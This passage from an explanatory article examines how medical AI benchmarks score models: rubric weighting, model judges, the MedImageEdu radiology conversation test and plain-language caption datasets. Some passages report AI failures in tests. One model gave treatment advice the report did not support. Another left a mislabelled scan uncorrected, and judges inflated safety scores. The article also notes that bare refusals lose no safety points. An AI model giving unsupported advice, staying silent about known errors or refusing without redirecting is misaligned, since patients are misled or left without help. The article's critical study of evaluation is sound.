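*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a rubric for this weakness before it is used, by calculating the highest score a reply could keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. For the mole rubric, this score is 75% if the examination is the only essential criterion. The paper reports that in 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics from two general tests of AI agents, the less essential criteria carried more of the points. Experts simulated by GPT-5.5 judged what was essential, so people need to check that count.

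Another remedy is to report the worst errors separately. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, a 2026 study of a system that explains check-up results, does this for critical failures so that good marks elsewhere can't hide them in an average. But it counts only harmful statements in its safety score, and counts omissions under accuracy, grounding and usefulness. The long reply about the mole could therefore get full marks for safety.

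### What the points reward

Completeness accounts for 39% of HealthBench's criteria and communication quality for 8%, according to Inspect Evals. A long reply is more likely to meet completeness criteria, and only some rubrics penalize excess. This may help explain why physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 0.13, against 0.49 for the models of April 2025. The scores alone don't show whether doctors write poor chat replies or the rubrics reward a thoroughness that busy doctors don't attempt. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor with 525 conversations between clinicians and models, adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

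The wording of criteria also affects the score. Suppose a rubric gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of growth, colour and itching. A reply that mentions only itching gets all 6, but it would get 2 if the physicians had written three separate 2-point criteria. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split such criteria in HealthBench Professional and had the same judge mark the same replies again. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. Splitting criteria that demanded "all of the following" raised scores by 19 points, because replies could earn partial credit. The ranking of six models did not change, so combined criteria matter more when judging whether 60% is good enough than when choosing between two models.

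Graders who follow a rubric also can't penalize an answer for omitting something the rubric's writers forgot. Dixit and Hosseini had five models check rubrics for such gaps, and in 89% of the conversations, most of the five found that the rubric lacked a criterion for something the user's message called for. No physician has confirmed those gaps, and the models often disagreed about which criteria were faulty, so the 89% is a reason to check the rubrics, not a measured error rate.

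According to *MedRealMM*, neither HealthBench nor HealthBench Professional includes images, so a high score on either doesn't show that a model can advise a patient who sends a photograph. *MedRealMM* applies a similar scoring rule to consultations that include patients' own pictures, with each criterion worth between −20 and +20 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more of the positive criteria than the doctors who had originally replied, but they also triggered more penalties, and the doctors scored higher overall. *MedRealMM* raises any negative case score to zero, so a harmful reply lowers a model's average no more than a useless one.

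### The case for a model judge

Marking one model's replies to all of HealthBench takes 48,562 decisions. At a minute each, physicians would need about 800 hours, and they would have to start again with every new model. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of models used as judges in healthcare, describes a study in which a model took 22 seconds to score each summary of a patient's records, while physicians took about ten minutes. The model's scores agreed closely with the physicians' scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.82.

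An LLM judge can also apply the same written instructions to every answer without getting tired, which is an advantage when eight clinicians can disagree as much as those in the emergency-care study did. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between an AI assistant and 112 surgical patients. The judge put 93.1% of the exchanges in the same category as physicians did. Agreement was lowest, at 84.9%, for false positives, one of the two categories of error.

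Evidence from other tasks is more mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but large differences between tasks, rubrics and models. A judge that works for surgical questions needs to be checked again before it is used for other tasks, such as the radiology conversations of Yao and colleagues.

### Where model judges go wrong

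Model judges are better at recognizing false statements than at noticing what is missing. Genovese and colleagues tested five open models, most of them from 2024, as judges of answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the experts' verdict 98% of the time on scientific consensus, but only 68% on missing content, 70% on the extent of possible harm and 49% on empathy. A rubric helps judges notice missing content by telling them exactly what to look for, but only if the physicians included the item in the rubric.

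Judges can also rank answers well but score them too generously. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's scores with those of four clinicians on nine answers about complex HIV cases. In the table, the rank correlation measures how similarly GPT-4o and the clinicians ordered the answers, and weighted kappa measures how closely their scores matched, after allowing for chance. Both would be 1 for perfect agreement.

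| What they rated | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of the question | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Reasoning | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Knowledge | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Safety | 0.82 | 0.51 |

GPT-4o came closest to the clinicians' ranking on safety, but its safety scores were 1.22 points higher than theirs on a scale from 0 to 5. A developer could use such a judge to pick the safer of two models, but the high scores would be misleading about whether either was safe enough. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison covered only nine answers. GPT-4o was also given a reference answer for comparison. When the researchers removed the reference, GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.73 points on average, which suggests that it missed errors it would have caught with the reference.

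The judges in *MedRealMM* erred in the other direction. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored the same 200 replies 7 to 10 points lower than a panel of physicians did, mostly because the physicians awarded positive criteria more readily. An evaluator therefore has to measure a judge's bias on the task at hand before correcting for it. The three judges also agreed more with each other (0.87 to 0.89 on a chance-corrected scale) than with the physicians (0.81 to 0.83). The models may share scoring tendencies that physicians don't have, so adding a second model as a judge may not expose the first one's mistakes.

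One such habit is a preference for text written by models. Genovese and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even when human readers preferred the human version. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found a similar preference in six open models that judged German hospital texts. They showed each judge a human-written and a model-written discharge summary, then swapped the order. The judges changed their choice for 17% to 34% of the pairs, and all six switched towards the model's text more often than towards the human's. The reason could be the text's fluent style or the judges' familiarity with the way models write, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. A preference for fluent text would be especially risky in patient education, where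 fluent reassurance can be wrong.

However, judges can sometimes recognize that a fluent answer is wrong. In the test of answers to patients' questions, researchers also wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted medical consensus, and the five models detected almost all of them.

Pakull and colleagues also had the judges look for clinical errors in letters to cancer patients. The judges found between 13% (MedGemma 27B) and 90% of the errors that experts had marked. The judge that found 90% agreed least with the experts overall, probably because it also raised many false alarms. Overall agreement is a poor measure of a judge when errors are rare. If 10 of 100 passages contain an error, a judge that passes every passage agrees with the experts 90% of the time but finds no errors. For patient-facing use, an evaluator would need to know how many of the dangerous replies a judge catches, and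 clinicians would first have to find enough of those replies to test it on.

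## Can a model explain a scan to a patient in conversation?

Patients usually ask more than one question about a scan. They may want to know where the problem is on the image, misunderstand part of the answer, and then ask about something else. MedImageEdu, the radiology test that Yao and colleagues published in April 2026, measures how well a model handles a whole conversation of this kind.

### A consultation between two language models

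Each of the 150 cases consists of a radiology report and its images. One hundred come from Eurorad, a collection of peer-reviewed teaching cases, which often include several kinds of scan, or scans from different dates. The other 50 come from two collections of chest X-rays. Yao and colleagues kept only cases where a picture would help the patient and where the report and images contain the answer.

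The model being tested plays the doctor. It receives the report and images and lists the main points the patient should understand. It then greets the patient, summarizes the findings in two or three sentences and explains that they won't discuss treatment decisions. After that, it covers the points one at a time and answers the patient's questions. The conversation should end only when the model has covered every point and the patient has no more questions.

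Another language model plays the patient. It has the same report and images, plus a profile that the doctor model can't see. The profile may specify high or low education, or high or low health literacy (familiarity with common medical ideas). It may also make the patient angry, anxious or confused. The doctor model has to work out these traits from the patient's messages and adjust its explanations.

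The doctor model has to check understanding by teach-back, in which the patient repeats the message in their own words. For example, the model might explain that an X-ray shows no sign of pneumonia, and the patient might reply, "So my lungs are healthy." Before moving on, the model should point out that the X-ray has ruled out only one problem.

When a patient asks where to look, the doctor model can write instructions for an image generator, GPT Image 1.5, which adds arrows, circles or labels to a scan or makes a simple sketch. The doctor model then receives the picture and explains it to the patient. All the models use the same generator, so differences between their results don't come from differences in image generators.

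The doctor model must also decline questions about treatment, medication or further tests unless the report covers them. It must refuse politely, without adding an explanation.

### How five scores become one

A model judge scores the conversation and the pictures on five dimensions. The shares in this table follow from how Yao and colleagues average the scores.

| Dimension | What the judge looks for | Share of overall score |
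|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Clear structure, coverage of the planned points, teach-back | 16.7% |
| Safety and scope | Statements that the report supports, refusal of questions beyond it | 16.7% |
| Language quality | Clear, plain wording that responds to the patient's concern | 16.7% |
| Drawing quality | Five pass-or-fail criteria for the drawing instructions | 41.7% |
| Image-text response quality | The final answer and its picture, judged together | 8.3% |

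The five drawing criteria are whether the report supports every mark, whether the picture is as simple as possible, whether it shows what the patient asked to see, whether the original scan stays unaltered, and whether the instructions are precise enough to follow. The final answer counts as a sixth criterion with the same weight as each of these. The overall score is therefore:

conversation score = (consultation + safety + language) / 3

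image score = (5 × drawing + final answer) / 6

overall score = (conversation score + image score) / 2

GPT-5.1, for example, had a conversation score of 0.772 and an image score of 0.908, which average 0.840.

This formula gives drawing instructions two and a half times the weight of safety. If GPT-5.1 had scored zero for safety and its other scores had stayed the same, its overall score would have been 0.73, still the second highest of the 13 models. The judge's rubric limits the safety score to 2.5 out of 5 for even one clear piece of unsupported treatment or diagnostic advice, but that limit applies only to the safety score, so a model that gives such advice can still get a high overall score.

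### Results for 13 models

| Model | Consultation | Safety and scope | Language | Drawing | Final answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.874 | 0.652 | 0.790 | 0.906 | 0.921 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.870 | 0.634 | 0.768 | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.756 | 0.436 | 0.620 | 0.780 | 0.638 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.812 | 0.442 | 0.760 | 0.694 | 0.626 | 0.677 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.638 | 0.444 | 0.624 | 0.624 | 0.733 | 0.606 |
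| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.766 | 0.392 | 0.728 | 0.477 | 0.869 | 0.586 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.666 | 0.374 | 0.644 | 0.522 | 0.747 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.770 | 0.470 | 0.726 | 0.389 | 0.666 | 0.545 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.584 | 0.334 | 0.592 | 0.427 | 0.705 | 0.488 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.514 | 0.288 | 0.580 | 0.305 | 0.677 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.520 | 0.332 | 0.524 | 0.190 | 0.604 | 0.359 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.452 | 0.248 | 0.542 | 0.155 | 0.576 | 0.320 |
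| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.370 | 0.206 | 0.436 | 0.085 | 0.629 | 0.256 |

GPT-5.1 came first on every dimension. All 13 are models of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Every model scored lower on safety and scope than on consultation or language. The same was true on average in all 20 disease groups, so a few difficult topics can't explain the gap. GPT-5.1's score of 0.652 is about 3.3 on the judge's scale of 0 to 5, where 3 means the conversation mostly stayed within its limits, with minor slips or one weak refusal. But the average could also be almost the same if half of the conversations scored 4 and the other half scored 2.5 because the model gave unsupported advice.

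One simulated patient asked InternVL3.5-38B whether to push for surgery right away or wait a month and repeat the scan. The model recommended moving quickly towards surgery and tissue testing rather than waiting. Yao and colleagues count this as a safety failure because the report doesn't support any recommendation about treatment. Their judgement is reasonable because the model knew little about the patient beyond the report.

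But a model that refused to answer would lose no points, even if it didn't tell the patient whom to ask. For the woman with the changing mole, a refusal alone would be less safe than advice to see her GP before she travels. The safety score therefore mainly measures whether a model keeps to the report, and a high score is weak evidence that patients would be safe after talking to it.

### Good answers with badly marked images

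InternVL3.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B scored almost the same for their final answers (0.629 and 0.626), but InternVL3.5-2B scored only 0.085 for its drawing instructions, while Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.694. A good final answer is therefore poor evidence that a model can direct a patient to the right place on a scan. One likely reason is that the report already describes the finding in words, so a model can explain it without locating it. The gap between a single model's two scores is harder to interpret, because the judge marks drawing instructions as pass or fail and the final answer as a whole.

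Yao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-year-old girl whose first ultrasound showed bright specks in the portal vein, which carries blood from the gut to the liver. The specks were gone two hours later. The simulated patient asked to see where the specks were on Image 1 and how the same area looked on Image 4. The better response used only those two images and circled the vein in each. The weaker one kept all four images and put the label "Bright dots in portal vein" on an image of the girl's bladder.

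The two written explanations were very similar and ended with the same teach-back question, so someone who read only the text would probably miss the mistake. The drawing tool partly caused it by labeling the bladder image despite instructions not to. But the doctor model received the finished picture before writing its answer and didn't mention the wrong label.

Other failures appeared only because the conversation continued. Qwen3-VL-32B kept summarizing the report for two more turns after the patient had no further questions. MedGemma-27B showed the patient its private checklist, including a note that it had used plain language.

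A third example is harder to judge. A patient asked GPT-5-nano which ligaments are usually damaged when the shin bone slips forward, and the model repeated parts of the report instead of answering. Yao and colleagues treat this as a failure to answer. However, the instructions also told the model not to analyse causes that the report doesn't cover, so it may have been following that instruction. In that case, it should have told the patient that it couldn't answer.

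### Angry patients and well-informed ones

The models scored lowest with angry patients, averaging 2.56 on the five-point scale, against 3.24 with anxious patients and 3.23 with confused ones. This pattern held in each of the three case collections, with angry patients always the hardest group. Low health literacy was not the main difficulty, since the models averaged 0.17 points higher with low-literacy patients than with high-literacy ones.

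The averages hide large differences between model families. The GPT models scored 0.63 points higher with low-literacy patients than with high-literacy ones, while the InternVL3.5 models scored 0.46 points lower. GPT-5.1 had its lowest score, 3.63, with high-literacy patients rather than angry ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that the stronger models have become good at simplifying. Well-informed patients may also ask harder questions that lead a model to go beyond the report, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

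The result for angry patients has a similar problem. An angry patient may refuse to repeat an explanation or keep changing the subject, which gives the doctor model fewer chances to earn points for teach-back and for covering its list. Human doctors might also score lower with such patients. Without their scores for comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the models.

### How closely the judge matches radiologists

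To check the judge, Yao and colleagues had two radiologists compare pairs of model outputs for 50 cases and choose the better one on each dimension and overall. They then used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, to compare the radiologists' choices with those implied by the judge's scores.

The radiologists agreed with each other in 85.1% of comparisons (kappa 0.708), and the judge agreed with them in 79.1% (kappa 0.584). Chance agreement was about 50% for both.

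That is good enough to separate models with very different scores, but not to establish that GPT-5.1 is better than GPT-5-mini, which scored only 0.03 points lower. When Yao and colleagues recalculated the conversation scores by disease, GPT-5-mini scored higher, at 3.54 to GPT-5.1's 3.44.

The check also can't show whether the judge scores every model too generously, as GPT-4o did with the HIV answers, so GPT-5.1's true safety score could be well below 0.652. Radiologists chose the better wording, so the comparison provides no evidence that patients would find it clearer.

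### What the doctor and patient models already know

MedImageEdu gives the doctor model the written report, so it doesn't test whether the model can read a scan unaided. Some images also provide help, such as the first ultrasound in the portal vein case, which had three white arrows pointing at the specks and a caption explaining what they were. The test is therefore most relevant to services that explain finished reports, such as a hospital's patient website, and much less relevant to someone who uploads a scan or a photograph of a mole before any doctor has examined it.

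The simulated patient also has the report. If it repeats an explanation correctly, it may have taken the answer from the report or from its own medical knowledge, regardless of the health literacy level in its profile. The judge gives the model points for asking the patient to repeat the message and for correcting mistakes, so the model can earn full marks for teach-back even if the patient has learned nothing.

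*Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) focuses more on understanding, but only for text. It describes a small chatbot trained with rewards based on how well simulated patients understood their information in simulated hospital discharges. Neither project measured what a real person understood.

### Does simpler wording keep the meaning?

An explanation also has to put the findings into plain words without changing their meaning. Two test collections from Seoul National University examine this step separately, without a conversation.

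For *MedLayBench-V* (2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues took 79,793 captioned images from medical papers and added a plain-language version of each caption. A program identified medical terms and details such as sizes and positions in the original caption, then replaced terms with wording from MedlinePlus, a health information service of the US National Library of Medicine. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, turned the resulting clumsy draft into readable sentences. They told the model to follow the original caption wherever the draft differed from it.

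Jang and colleagues used image search as one check of whether the simplified captions kept their meaning. For each caption, they used BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, to search for the right image among 9,927 test images. If simplifying the captions had removed identifying details, the search should have failed more often. BiomedCLIP ranked the right image first for 32.5% of the original captions and 32.1% of the simplified ones.

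Across eight matching models, searches in both directions succeeded an average of 11.4% of the time with the original captions and 11.3% with the plain ones. The average fell to 2.0% when Llama simplified the captions without the medical term lists, partly because it replaced specific conditions with vague phrases such as "lung problem".

Image search can still fail to detect that a caption lacks a detail that matters to a patient, because the caption may fit its image better than any other even without that detail. Some of the published plain captions lack such details. One omits a 9 mm measurement from an ultrasound. Another changes "left hip joint" to "the main joint on this leg", so a patient couldn't tell which leg it means or be sure which joint.

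Two radiologists and a lay reader rated 100 of the caption pairs and gave them an average of 4.86 out of 5 for both factual correctness and completeness. Either such losses are uncommon or the raters didn't consider them serious. Simplifying the captions lowered their average reading level from grade 13.1 to grade 10.4, which is still well above the recommended sixth grade.

In *MedLayXPlain* (2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues used one model to write plain-language captions for medical images and another to check them. The collection has 122,789 images, most with a marked area to explain. Llama-3.1-70B rewrote each caption sentence by sentence and kept the medical term in brackets where it first appeared. Qwen3.5-27B, which accepts images, then compared the plain caption with the image and the original caption. It gave up to two points each for the type of scan, the anatomy, the completeness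 of the findings, factual correctness and readability. It accepted captions that scored ten and corrected those that scored seven to nine. The 6.7% of candidates that stayed below seven after repeated attempts were left out.

Comparing the text with the image can expose mistakes that comparing two captions would miss. The checker, Qwen3.5-27B, judged that 35% of the original captions contained errors and rewrote them, so the standard for correct meaning is partly its own work. It also missed some changes in meaning. In one brain scan caption, "mass effect", which means that a growth is pressing on the tissue around it, became "swelling".

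Two radiologists rated a sample of 100 plain captions 4.02 out of 5 for factual correctness, while two students without medical training rated them 4.73 for being understandable. Jang and colleagues warn that patients may feel they have fully understood a text that isn't quite accurate.

Unlike MedImageEdu, MedLayXPlain tests image reading, because in its main task a model receives only the image with the area marked. The researchers tested 33 model configurations on 5,000 images. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 70.6 out of 100, followed by MedGemma-27B with 67.2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.1 and GPT-5.5 60.6. Most of the other medical models did poorly on readability, including Lingshu-7B with 33.8, so medical training doesn't by itself teach a model to write for patients. The test images differ from the photos patients usually take, with 1,500 microscope slides and only two close-up images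 of skin.

There are good reasons to doubt these scores. They come from a small model that Jang and colleagues trained to reproduce Qwen3.5-27B's marks. This scoring model gave a model with only 0.8 billion parameters 58.9 for factual correctness, more than Claude Opus 4.7 (55.4) or GPT-5.5 (53.7). In a follow-up test on 500 of the images, GPT-5.4-mini also received the expert caption describing the finding, yet it scored only 62.5 overall, compared with 61.2 on the full set without the caption. Either GPT-5.4-mini had already described most of the images correctly, or the scoring model's marks barely depend on whether the finding is right.

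The sample answers make the second explanation more plausible. GPT-5.5 suggested a stroke for a brain scan whose reference caption describes a tumour. The reference caption for an abdominal scan identifies the marked area as pancreatic cancer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and MedGemma-27B all placed the area in or near a kidney. The four models may have made the same mistake, or the reference may be wrong. A radiologist would have to look at the scan to determine which.

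## Do good marks on the parts add up to a good whole?

A model that gets good marks for reading images, medical knowledge and explaining can still fail most patients who need all three. Whether it does depends on how often its failures on the three skills occur in the same cases, which can't be worked out from separate marks.

### What task batteries contain

Developers often respond to doubts about a single test by adding more tests. In *ClinFusion*, Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) used 24 benchmarks to evaluate medical models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The benchmarks are divided into five parts: questions about flat images, questions about three-dimensional scans, text-only medical knowledge, written radiology reports, and instruction-following, which here means answering in the required format. The larger of the two main models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 93.8% on Chinese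 licensing questions, 81.7% on multiple-choice questions about abdominal CT scans and 98.9% on instruction-following. None of the five parts measures how well the model explains a finding to a patient.

*VOLMO* (Qin, Chung and colleagues, 2026) follows the order of a clinic visit more closely. It tested a small model on describing eye images, then on detecting and grading disease, and finally on writing an assessment and treatment plan. The stages use different material, including labelled collections of eye images for grading and 40 published case reports for the plans. Readers therefore can't tell whether poor grading leads to bad plans for the same patients. The last stage combines images with a patient's history, but its score measures only how similar the model's text is to what clinicians wrote.

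In *VisionUnite*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) asked three linked questions about each of 180 retinal photographs, and three senior ophthalmologists marked the answers. Their model was about as accurate as an ophthalmologist with one year of experience and much more accurate than GPT-4V and Gemini Pro, both now long out of date. Its developers had trained it on other images from the same collection, which gave it an advantage over those two models.

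*Towards Better Dental AI*, by Hao, Fan and colleagues, introduces a training collection that includes 296,000 simulated conversations in which a radiologist explains a dental X-ray to a patient in plain language. The paper's benchmark consists of 1,069 questions about 100 X-rays, and GPT-4o did best of 64 models, with 43.31%. However, the score does not measure how well a model holds such a conversation.

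None of these four batteries combines structured image questions, a knowledge examination and patient-education tasks, so a reader usually has to collect a model's three marks from separate studies. GPT-5.1, for example, got 65.5% on the specialist image questions that Asadi and colleagues used, 72.6% on the radiology examination that Huang and colleagues used, and 0.84 in the patient conversations of Yao and colleagues. Those figures come from different cases, so they can't show how often GPT-5.1 would do all three things well for the same person.

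### How often all three succeed together

Suppose a model reads the image correctly for 70% of patients, knows the relevant facts for 80% and explains well to 75%. The share of patients for whom it does all three depends on how much the failures overlap.

| How the failures fall | Patients with at least one failure | Patients with all three parts right |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same patient | 75 | 25 |
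| Independently of each other | 58 | 42 |
| On the same patients as far as possible | 30 | 70 |

If no patient is affected by more than one failure, the failures affect 30 + 20 + 25 = 75 patients, and the model gets everything right for the other 25. The failures can't affect more than 75 patients, so the lowest possible rate is 25%. The highest possible rate is 70%, because the model misreads the images of 30 patients. This happens when all the gaps in knowledge and bad explanations fall among those 30. If the failures are independent, the model knows the facts for 80% of the 70 patients whose images it read correctly, which is 56, and explains well to 75% of those, which is 42.

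The same reasoning gives limits for any number of parts:

lowest joint rate = sum of the success rates − (number of parts − 1), or 0 if this is negative

highest joint rate = the lowest single success rate

The lowest possible rate of success on all parts together falls quickly as parts are added. If a model succeeds on each of five parts 90% of the time, it succeeds on all five between 50% and 90% of the time, and 59% of the time if failures are independent.

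There is little reason to assume that results on the different parts are independent. A rare disease may be hard to recognize, recall facts about and explain, which would push the joint rate towards the upper limit. A common cancer may be easy to identify but hard to discuss with a frightened patient, which would lower the joint rate.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence on whether one error leads to another. When VisionUnite answered the opening question about an image wrongly, it answered the next question correctly in 66.67% of cases and at least one of the next two correctly in 86.67%. The model therefore usually recovered from a wrong first answer, but the later questions may have been easier or contained hints. For eyes with several diseases, its accuracy rose from 44% on the opening question to 78% on the next one.

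To measure the joint rate, the share of cases in which a model does all three parts well, an evaluator has to test the model on the same cases from start to finish. The evaluator would give it each patient's photograph and message, let it reply without help, and record whether it read the image correctly, applied the right facts and explained them well. If the joint rate is near 42%, about 375 cases would be enough to measure it to within five percentage points either way. Clinicians could mark that many replies for an important decision, but could hardly do so for every new version of a model.

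The calculation above makes sense only after the evaluator sets a pass mark for each explanation. An answer to an image question is right or wrong, but a rubric score of 75% could mean that three quarters of the explanations were excellent and the rest useless, or that every explanation earned three quarters of its points.

It also counts only patients for whom every part went right, though others may still get the right advice. The growth and itching of the woman's mole already justify a referral, so a model that missed the nearly black patch could still send her to a doctor. The complete system may therefore do better than its weakest part for some patients, and an end-to-end test would show that too.

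### Errors that never reach the explanation

When the parts are tested separately, the model usually starts each one with correct information. The examination question describes the mole accurately in words, and Yao and colleagues supply a radiologist's report before the conversation begins. If a model misreads a photograph in one test, the mistake doesn't affect its mark in the next.

In ordinary use, a model works from its own reading of the image. If it misreads the mole as evenly brown, it may apply the referral rule correctly to the wrong facts and then reassure the woman in clear, kind language. In the example above, if the quality of the explanation is independent of whether the image is misread, 30% × 75% = 22.5% of patients receive a good explanation of a misread image. If the developer then raises the share of good explanations from 75% to 95%, the model's marks go up, but the share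 of patients who receive a good explanation of a misread image also rises, to 28.5%.

Even a test of a single part may include help that a patient wouldn't have. When Yuan and colleagues score radiology reports, they tell the model why the doctor ordered the scan and which areas of the body the reference report covers. They give the reason for the scan because radiologists normally know it, and the areas because a judge otherwise can't tell whether the model invented an extra finding or the original radiologist didn't mention it. When they withheld this information, scores fell substantially for both models they compared, and the difference between the two nearly disappeared. Someone who uploads a CT scan at home can't usually tell the model where to look, so the published scores may overstate how well the models work for that use.

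A few evaluators do test faulty input. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) describes a set of orthopaedic tasks, one of which pairs an image with text that contradicts it. A model passes only if it points out the contradiction. It fails if, for example, it accepts the text and describes a torn knee ligament when the image is a shoulder MRI.

Evaluators could directly measure how much misreading an image lowers the explanation score by running the explanation step twice on the same cases, once with the model's own reading and once with a correct one, and comparing the scores. Jang and colleagues did something similar when they gave GPT-5.4-mini an expert caption along with the image, but doubts about their scoring model make the result hard to interpret.

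### What an average hides

The three marks in the example average 75%, which is higher than the joint rate can be. The average of unequal marks is always higher than the joint rate, because the joint rate can't exceed the lowest mark.

Averaging also lets a high score for explanation offset a low score for reading images. A second model that reads the image correctly in 50% of cases, gets the facts right in 80% and explains well in 95% has the same 75% average. Its lowest possible joint rate is also 25%, but its highest is 50% instead of 70%. A buyer who compared only the averages would see no difference between the models, even though the second misreads half of the images.

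Qin and colleagues report a similar spread within one part of their test battery. They used F1, a score that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. VOLMO scored 92.62% for grading macular holes, which are small breaks in the centre of the retina, and 46.80% for grading diabetic retinopathy. The average, about 70%, is misleading for both diseases. Two healthcare professionals also rated the readability of VOLMO's image descriptions at 4.41 out of 5, against 2.38 for the much larger MedGemma-27B. A person with diabetes who judged the model by its writing would not know that it grades diabetic retinopathy badly.

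A combined examination mark can hide whether a model is weaker on text or image questions. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) combined 134 text questions with 147 image questions from the 2022 Korean medical licensing examination. Ministral-3-8B-Reasoning scored 16.3 points higher on text than on images, while Qwen3-VL-2B scored 9 points higher on images. A combined score also depends on how its parts are weighted. In Yao and colleagues' radiology test, drawing instructions count for more than safety.

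### Steps that belong to no test

If the woman's photograph is blurred, the best reply is to ask for another one. That step comes between reading the image and explaining it, and the usual tests don't allow for it. The same is true of asking whether the mole has bled, or of handing the conversation to a nurse when the patient describes an emergency.

A model can even lose marks on a test battery for asking for a clearer image. In their instruction-following test, Yuan and colleagues use a program to check whether each answer has the prescribed format. A model that wrote "Please send a sharper photo" instead of an answer in that format would presumably fail, even if the request was sensible.

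Some test batteries include a few of these steps as separate tasks. *GastroGPT* describes a model for digestive diseases that experts rated on seven tasks in simulated cases, including gathering more history, making referrals and counselling patients. The model averaged 8.3 out of 10, compared with 5.6 to 7.8 for the general-purpose models, and was ahead on six of the seven tasks. This evaluation is broader than most, but a good rating for history-taking doesn't show that a model will stop to ask for more history while explaining something else.

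A model that doesn't answer in the required format can appear to lack medical knowledge. MedGemma 1.5 4B followed the format in only 27.4% of Yuan and colleagues' instruction tests and scored 18.7 on PMC-VQA, a set of medical image questions. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low image score largely to badly formatted answers. This is plausible because MedGemma 1.5 did much better on Ghosh and colleagues' brain scan questions.

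### Different tests, different winners

In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which the same models did not do best on every test. They should have if the tests all measured the same general ability. The study compared three general-purpose models and two specialized tools for clinicians, all on text alone. The figures below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

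| System | MedQA, 500 questions | HealthBench, 500 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Gemini scored highest on the MedQA examination and GPT-5.2 scored highest on the HealthBench conversations. The other three systems kept the same order on both, so the rankings are related, but the gaps between systems changed much more. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, which could easily be luck, and a hospital that had seen only those results would have considered the two equal. On HealthBench, Claude led by 14.4 points.

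Part of the change may come from the tests. OpenAI created HealthBench, and EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* notes that familiarity with the questions could explain some of the general models' advantage. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* reports that the study's peer reviewers raised the same concern.

Oermann and colleagues responded by adding 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve clinicians judged the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and also preferred the general models. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that such overall rankings favour the general models because they are more fluent.

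OpenEvidence called for the paper's retraction, alleging contaminated data and an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann said that the authors stood by the study and had disclosed their relevant interests. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence beat the general models, but Spichak reports that the company helped develop and carry out its data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers. Neither result establishes which kind of tool is better, and the reversal shows how much a ranking can depend on who chooses the questions and how they choose them.

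Rankings can also change between tasks on the same kind of scan. Yuan and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions and write reports on scans from AMOS, a collection of abdominal CT scans. For the reports, F1 combines the share of the model's findings that match the reference report and the share of the reference findings that the model includes.

| Task on AMOS scans | ClinFusion-8B | ClinFusion-32B | Gemini 3 Flash |
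|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 80.2 | 81.7 | about 64 |
| Written report, F1 | 12.0 | 16.1 | 23.4 |

ClinFusion was much better at choosing among stated findings, but Gemini was better at producing findings unprompted. Both models did poorly at the second task, which is closer to what a patient with an unexplained scan needs.

Small changes in ranking deserve less attention, because models with scores as close as those of the five that Huang and colleagues compared will often swap places by chance on another test of about 100 questions.

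### Do the marks predict performance on real work?

One remedy is to test many more tasks. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) starts with a list of 121 healthcare tasks, from suggesting a diagnosis to scheduling staff. Twenty-nine clinicians reviewed an earlier version of the list, and the researchers then assembled 37 text benchmarks to cover its 22 subcategories. They kept 14 of the datasets private, partly so that developers couldn't train models on them.

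The nine models tested, all from 2024 or early 2025, scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on patient communication and between 0.63 and 0.77 on clinical decision support. The models may be better at communicating with patients than at supporting decisions, but the two ranges aren't strictly comparable because a panel of three model judges scored free-text answers, while questions with fixed answers were scored by exact matching. The panel's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.43).

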